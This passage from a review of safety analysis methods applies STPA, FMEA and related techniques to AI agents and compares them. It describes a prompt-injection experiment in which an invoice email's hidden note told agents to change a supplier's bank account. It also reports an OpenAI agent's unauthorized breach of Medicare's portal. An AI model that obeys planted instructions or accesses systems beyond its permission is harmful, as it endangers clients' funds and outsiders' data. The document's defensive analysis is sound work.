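Prompt injection can cause the unsafe control action in the second row, but so can an innocent coincidence, such as two clients having the same surname. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates deliberate theft of data through an agent's tools from accidental exposure. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a calendar agent moves a meeting and explains to the user's coworkers that the user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. No attacker is involved, so a team that worked only from MITRE ATLAS could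 easily miss this kind of leak.

### From requirement to evidence

A first draft of a requirement might be, "The system shall not attach a client's file to an email unless the recipient is on that client's list of approved addresses."

The firm could put this rule in the model's instructions, or have a second model screen outgoing messages. Either would stop many attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If a screen catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

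1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Doshi and colleagues therefore want a separate program to check each tool call before it takes effect. This program applies the rule even after an attacker has completely fooled the model.

The requirement also doesn't cover the case where the agent pastes the merger terms into the body of an email and attaches nothing. Doshi and colleagues address this by applying a source's restrictions to any information derived from it. A simple version for the law firm is "Once the agent has opened a client's file, the system shall send its messages only to that client's approved addresses, until the agent restarts with an empty memory." The agent can then no longer write to one client about another's papers, a restriction the law firm should welcome.

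Some actions need a more flexible rule. Doshi and colleagues propose four levels of enforcement, which the firm might use like this:

| Level | Use in the law firm |
|---|---|
| Always block | Client information going to an unapproved address |
| Always require | An entry in the client's record for every file sent |
| Allow without asking | The firm's public brochure going to anyone |
| Ask a person | A file with no client label |

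The last level, human approval, has to be used rarely. People who must approve 200 messages a day soon stop reading them, but they may read five carefully.

The claim for the assurance case is that no email can cause the agent to send a client's information to an unapproved address. It rests on four smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every message passes through the checking program | Attempts to get data out by other routes, such as web requests and calendar invitations |
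| The program applies the rules correctly | Automated analysis of the rules, and tests of the finished program |
| Files carry the right client label | An audit of randomly chosen files |
| The agent cannot change labels or approved addresses | Attempts to change them from the agent's own account |

For the third claim, an audit of 300 files that found no errors would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong.

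Doshi and colleagues have published evidence of the second kind for their calendar agent. They described its tools and rules in Alloy, a formal modeling language, and used a program to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify attendees under the rules. The result depends on correct labels, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

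### An invoice with a hidden note

An experiment in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), a paper named after a small operating-system kernel, shows why the fourth claim matters. A team of agents processes invoices, and a coordinating agent can register who gets paid. The researchers first analysed which agents could pass text to which others, and predicted that the text of an email could reach the coordinating agent.

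They then sent the team a malicious email. It came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox, and carried a genuine invoice. A note inside told any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving payment. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, passed along by two other agents. (That is how often the instruction arrived, which is different from how often money would have gone astray.)

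In a redesigned team, the researchers replaced one agent with a simple program that extracts a few fixed fields from each email. Neither team went beyond what the analysis had predicted. The law firm can't use this fix because its agent has to read whole letters. For such cases, the paper advises taking private data, or the power to act, away from any agent that untrusted text can reach.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the law firm's argument. An attacker who takes over a client's mailbox can read the papers the agent sends to her approved address, so the loss occurs even though the claim about unapproved addresses remains true. The assurance case needs another claim, perhaps that a lawyer telephones the client before the agent sends anything especially sensitive.

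### Other analyses of agents

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, is used to look for gaps in a written description of how an organisation intends to control something. It produced about 50 findings. For example, the documents named somebody who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. The researchers also questioned whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes was short enough, given how quickly an agent acts.

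Carlucci and colleagues' STPA identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match what the deployed model can do. Their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine. Their results from it suggested that routine practice can gradually weaken safeguards. They warn that other analysts might find different hazards in the same documents, and that something missing from public documents may still exist inside a company.

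Two studies applied STPA to the software around a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a tool that itself uses a language model to carry out hazard analysis. The paper lists hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the results, and a report that goes out while it still contains known errors. It turns these findings into 29 principles, each tied to a specific point in the tool's code. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a six-part checklist of unsafe control actions to examine what could go wrong when data scientists modify language models that call other software. It found language models effective at working through the checklist.

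*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a newer counterpart to FMEA that links each failure to its causes, warning signs and controls. It adds failures of planning and action for agents, and failures of communication for groups of agents. This method would suit faults such as a tool that times out or changes its data format. It is less obviously suited to the law firm's problem, in which the email tool works correctly but the file it sends is the wrong one.

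These studies show that the techniques can identify hazards and produce requirements for agents, but not that agents built this way cause less harm. The closest thing to such evidence comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

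### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

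Many frameworks based on capability thresholds track the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so such a framework would probably have had a category for this. But the thresholds concern the worst a model could do. One of Meta's scenarios, for example, is a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. A breach with minor effects is much less severe than that, and less severe still than thousands of deaths.

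An FMEA would probably have missed it as well, because an agent's internet connection can work as designed while the agent enters a system without authorization. A HAZOP team might have found it by applying "other than" to the destination of each request. In an STPA, the command "connect to an outside system" is unsafe when the system's owner has not given permission, so nobody would have had to think of Medicare in particular. The requirement could be that a separate program blocks any attempt to log in to a system, or to get past its access controls, unless the system is on an approved list. The agent could still read public web pages.

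The STPA team would have reached that command only if its losses included harm to outsiders. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the developer and concentrated on the loss of the company's intellectual property and of human control over its internal systems and code, neither of which covers a foreign government's portal. The portal's owner could have listed a break-in through an ordinary TARA, whether the attacker was a person or software, but ratings based on the time and expertise a human needs might have overstated the attack's difficulty.

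The delay until September was a separate hazard, because the owner of a breached system can't fix the vulnerability or warn patients without knowing about the breach. In STPA terms, the control action "notify the owner" came too late. Carlucci and colleagues had found four control actions, including incident reporting, for which the public documents named nobody responsible.

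## Experiments that compare the techniques, and how often they are combined

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares three hazard analysis techniques by how many software safety requirements people identify with each and how long each takes. In late 2014, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used the techniques on three systems. All the students had some experience with embedded software, but most knew little about safety analysis.

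The researchers divided them at random into three groups of seven. Each group used every technique once and analysed every system once:

| System | Complexity | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Low | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Medium | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision warning | High | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This arrangement prevents a technique from looking good only because it went to the best group or the easiest system. Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the technique. It then had two hours for the analysis, and the members finished by merging their individual lists into one. The averages were:

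| Measure | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Coverage | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Recall is the number of requirements from one technique divided by the number from all three. Coverage is the same calculation for types of requirement, such as those for a missing input or a wrong output. The differences in effectiveness and the extra time STPA took were both statistically significant. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

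### What counts as a requirement found

Recall normally means the share of all the requirements that a technique finds. Nobody had a complete list of requirements for the three systems, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured recall against everything the groups had written down. The three recall figures add up to exactly 100%. That can happen only if no two techniques produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each technique that produced it. The second explanation is much more likely, because any group analysing train doors would probably write that they must stay closed while the train is moving.

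If so, "recall" is each technique's share of the entries, and three techniques that produced the same perfect list would score 33% each. The result still shows that the STPA groups wrote down roughly a third more requirements than the FMEA groups, and nearly twice as many as the fault tree groups. But the score doesn't measure whether a requirement was correct or how much it mattered.

The coverage figures may also be biased towards STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from a list of control flaws in a book by Leveson, who developed STPA. People using STPA are trained to look for those flaws. Even so, STPA's coverage was only slightly higher than FMEA's.

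Per hour of work, the STPA groups produced about 23% of the entries, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call FMEA and fault trees more efficient because they took fewer minutes. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with a longer session.

The 21 participants produced nine group lists of requirements, three for each technique, so one unusually diligent group could change an average considerably. The participants were also beginners, and an engineer with ten years' experience of FMEA might get quite different results.

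Some experiments avoid the problem of the missing list by setting tasks with right and wrong answers. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and universities modelled aircraft systems, using both ordinary fault trees and a version that divides the tree to match the design's components. The new version made no significant difference to the number of correct or incorrect solutions. Marking solutions as right or wrong is more reliable, but it suits modelling exercises better than an open-ended search for hazards.

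### FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the hazards each method found instead of counting entries. They studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, with 20 years' experience in industry, then used FMEA and found 21. The researchers matched the two lists and sorted the hazards by type.

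The paper reports 13 hazards found by both techniques, 9 by STPA alone and 8 by FMEA alone. Its detailed table gives a different split because two of the STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA hazards. Counting each match once gives 11 found by both, 11 by STPA alone and 8 by FMEA alone, for the same total of 30.

Only the STPA included needless automatic braking, the ghost braking that worried SMIRK's developers, and only the FMEA included an attacker who pretends to be one of the car's sensors. FMEA is meant to find broken parts, but the researchers' version also allowed for security threats, as FMVEA does. The attack scored 5 out of 5 for severity, 1 for probability and 3 for detectability. Multiplying these gives a priority number of 15, the lowest of the 21 entries. The probability score corresponds to 0.01%, and there is no obvious way to check such a figure for an attack.

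Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two techniques gave similar results. STPA produced more detailed causes, especially delays and errors in communication. The researchers attribute this detail to its prompts about missing, unsafe and badly timed commands. Neither technique identified any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system. The researchers estimated afterwards that the two analyses took about the same time.

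Because a different person used each technique, differences between the results could come from the analysts rather than the techniques. The comparison also depends on the researchers' judgement of when two hazards are the same. For example, they counted an incorrect signal from the object detector as found only by STPA, and "erroneous radar and camera" as found only by FMEA. Another reviewer could easily treat these as one hazard.

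### Estimating what both analysts missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. Suppose an ecologist marks 22 fish and releases them, then later catches 19 fish and finds marks on 11. If marked fish are equally common in the rest of the lake, it holds about

22 × 19 / 11 = 38 fish.

The numbers are the same for the collision avoidance system once FMEA hazards that match the same STPA hazard are merged. The two analysts found 30 of an estimated 38 hazards.

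The calculation assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everybody, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on which entries are counted as the same hazard. If the two entries about the object detector are matched, it falls to about 35.

Even a rough figure would be useful in an assurance case, where "all credible hazards have been identified" is often assumed without evidence. A team could have two analysts work separately and report how much their hazard lists overlap. If only half of the entries matched, a reviewer would know that the search should continue.

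### Tests against flaws that really existed

A better test would use flaws that are already known, but not to the analysts. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project of this kind, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They were shown the problems that had come to light in service only afterwards.

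The specialists reported finding real flaws in design, requirements, operations and human-machine interaction. Independent teams using the standard methods had overlooked these flaws. More than 80% of the specialists had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

However, the choice of flaws gives STPA an advantage. When the standard methods reveal a flaw, the manufacturer normally fixes it before the aircraft enters service. The flaws that remain are mostly ones the standard methods missed, so almost any new method would look like an improvement. A fairer test would also include flaws that the standard methods had caught, to see how many STPA would miss.

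Most of the specialists also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with automation and human factors in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. The causes of that aircraft's two crashes were well known by then, so they formed this opinion with hindsight. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the findings come from the participants' own assessments.

STPA does not always find everything that the traditional techniques find. The FMEA of the collision avoidance system found eight hazards that the STPA missed. Supporters of STPA sometimes suggest that it does find everything, and *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several comparisons in which STPA found every cause that the traditional techniques found, and others besides. It also cites the collision avoidance study, as evidence that STPA finds more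 software errors and FMEA more component failures. The counts support this only weakly, because software errors made up about eight of the 11 hazards found by STPA alone and five of the eight found by FMEA alone.

### Common pairs of techniques

The comparisons reasonably support using two techniques, because each pair produced findings that one technique alone did not. The table includes some of the cases described earlier.

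| Pair | What each partner adds | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree and attack tree | Combinations of failures; an attacker's steps | Half of the 14 joint safety and security methods that Kolb and colleagues reviewed |
| STPA and FMEA | Unsafe commands; failures of parts, with a priority number | Collision avoidance: 11 hazards from STPA alone, 8 from FMEA alone, 11 from both |
| STPA and SHARD | People's actions; the machine's data and movements | MammoBot: 7 new or changed requirements from STPA alone, 13 from SHARD alone, 7 from both |
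| STPA and fault tree | Hazardous scenarios; the failures behind them | A robotic laboratory, in a study cited by Elizebeth and colleagues |
| HAZOP and fault tree | Deviations in messages; how they combine in an accident | The electric quarry |

Elizebeth and colleagues also cite two studies that combine STPA with FMEA because STPA has no step for rating risk. This reason for combining them doesn't depend on whether the two techniques find different hazards.

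These studies lack a comparison with two people using the same technique separately. A second FMEA of the collision avoidance system, by another engineer, would almost certainly have added some hazards too. Part of the benefit of combining techniques may therefore come from having someone else look at the design. A company with a small budget might do nearly as well by asking an outsider to repeat the analysis it already knows how to do. For software and human actions, though, there is enough evidence for STPA to make it a sensible choice for the second analysis.

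Counts of published methods are a poor guide to what companies do. The methods that Kolb and colleagues reviewed are researchers' proposals, and a new combination is easier to publish than a routine FMEA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, industry uses more than 100 safety analysis techniques but only a few regularly, most commonly fault trees and FMEA.

Companies may also not disclose that they use newer techniques. The specialists in the FAA project said that a manufacturer has little reason to show regulators what a new method has found, because doing so may lengthen certification and raise concerns the regulator would not otherwise have considered. If they are right, some of the best evidence about whether these techniques work is missing from the published record.

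### The cost of a full STPA

A small STPA can require little work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. The presentation describes the results as accurate but not exhaustive.

Google's software engineers have analysed much larger systems. Each analysis takes "engineer-weeks", according to Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. Google has also developed its own training because it needs more people who can apply STPA to its software. According to Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, one reason for the effort is that some losses, such as those of data privacy or data integrity, are never acceptable.

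Dealing with the results of an analysis often takes more work than the analysis itself. Elizebeth and colleagues used STPA to study flights between London Heliport and Silverstone by air taxis, which are small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Their analysis covered the aircraft's operator, air traffic control, the landing sites and the regulator, and identified 317 unsafe control actions.

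The team worked out the causes of only the 110 unsafe control actions it considered most important. That step yielded 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, which the team reduced to 124 distinct, high-priority requirements. Existing rules, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of these. If the remaining unsafe control actions had produced requirements at the same rate, the total would have been about 1,250. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, say that STPA of a complex system can lead to a few thousand requirements.

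### Ranking the results

To choose the 110, the team used a method that El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*. (They count 318 unsafe control actions in the same project, one more than Elizebeth and colleagues.) The method combines three ratings:

- how severe the worst resulting loss would be
- where the person or organisation giving the command sits in the control structure
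- how experts rate the action on factors such as likelihood and ease of detection

In one unsafe control action, the aerodrome tells an air taxi with a nearly empty battery to hold for too long. At worst the aircraft falls and everyone on board dies, so the severity is 20 on a scale from 1 to 20.

The regulator and companies in the project agreed on the scale, which covers commercial losses as well as injuries. Minor injuries score 10, while a serious loss of customer satisfaction scores 12. That may suit a business deciding what to work on next, but a safety case needs a list that never ranks customer dissatisfaction above injuries.

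Another problem is that the experts judge how likely an unsafe control action is before anyone has worked out how it could happen. If the cause is surprising, such as two correct systems giving contradictory commands, they may rate the action as unlikely, and then nobody looks for the cause. Elizebeth and colleagues stress that the ranking is meant to set the order of work, not to discard anything. But until the team returns to the other 207 unsafe control actions, an assurance case based on this analysis would have 207 unsupported goals.

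Chen and colleagues rank the requirements as well. They give each one a score of

0.4 × type + 0.3 × gap + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost.

"Type" is rated highest for a design that eliminates the cause and lowest for training and procedures, much like the order of preference in the machinery standard. "Gap" is rated high if existing regulations do not cover the requirement. "Time" and "cost" are rated high if the requirement is quick and cheap to meet. The final ranking also depends on the priority of the unsafe control action behind each requirement.

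Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A slow, expensive design change that eliminates a cause, and that regulations already require, scores 0.4. A quick, cheap training course that no regulation covers scores 0.6, although it offers weaker protection. Scoring the training higher makes sense if operators already comply with the regulations, but someone has to check that they do.

Both methods use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with small random changes to the scores. This shows whether the ranking would change if the experts disagreed slightly. The simulation cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share, and somebody still has to choose the weights, so the researchers' claim that it makes the ranking more objective is only partly true.

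Chen and colleagues report that the air taxi project's findings contributed to CAP3141, an official publication for regulators, operators and landing sites on the risks of air taxi operations. A list of 124 requirements is much easier for a regulator to act on than one of more than a thousand.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can write a long list of unsafe control actions in minutes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests that a fixed procedure would let models do more of the analysis and human experts less. Whether that saves time depends mainly on how long experts take to check the output. If a model proposed 1,000 unsafe control actions and an expert spent three minutes on each, the review would take 50 hours, as long as the whole analysis of the training programme.

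The number of entries is therefore a particularly bad way to judge a model. A model could score highly on the Stuttgart experiment's recall measure by listing the same hazards repeatedly or listing hazards that the design makes impossible. A useful test would measure how many of the model's entries experts accepted, how many known hazards the model missed and how long the review took. The security tool that Mitra and colleagues built for medical devices, for example, relies on an analyst to discard attacks that would fail.

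### Whether better analysis prevents accidents

None of these comparisons followed systems into service to see whether the ones with better analysis had fewer accidents. Google has come closest, claiming that its early STPA pilot would probably have prevented major incidents. But the cause of an incident is easier to recognise afterwards than to pick out beforehand from a list of hundreds.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an outage that shows what such an analysis can reveal. Each of Google's internal services has a quota of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The obvious unsafe control action is to reduce a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had worked hard on the program's calculations but had paid less attention to the usage figures it received, which came from several data collectors through a complicated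 process.

In 2021 the program received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could step in. But nobody received a message about the pending cut, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

STPA would lead an analyst to both problems, because it requires considering what happens when feedback is wrong or missing. A HAZOP team could also have found them by applying the guide words "incorrect" to the usage figures and "no" to the warning. The outage is therefore a good argument for using systematic analysis, but a weaker one for choosing STPA.

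Falzone and Treynor Sloss also report that Google's analyses have found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers dealt with before they led to an outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not compare outage rates with those of similar services that had no such analysis. Some of the scenarios might never have occurred, and engineers might have found others through ordinary testing.

Google could run a proper trial. It could choose similar services, analyse half of them at random and count the major outages in both halves over a year. Suppose a service normally has one major outage a year and STPA cuts that to one every two years. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of services needed in each half is about

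(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)² = 47.

The trial would need more than 47 analyses if some services are much less reliable than others. At a few engineer-weeks each, 47 analyses would be expensive, but a company of Google's size could afford them. Makers of robotaxis or hospital robots could not run the same trial by counting deaths or serious injuries, because these are too rare, but they could count lesser events such as emergency stops and broken traffic rules.

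There is even less evidence about security. The collision avoidance study includes only one attack, which nobody tried to carry out. Researchers could give two teams the same design, have one add a TARA to its usual hazard analysis, and then pay outside testers to attack both finished systems. Counting the successful attacks on each system would be more useful than comparing the lengths of the teams' lists.
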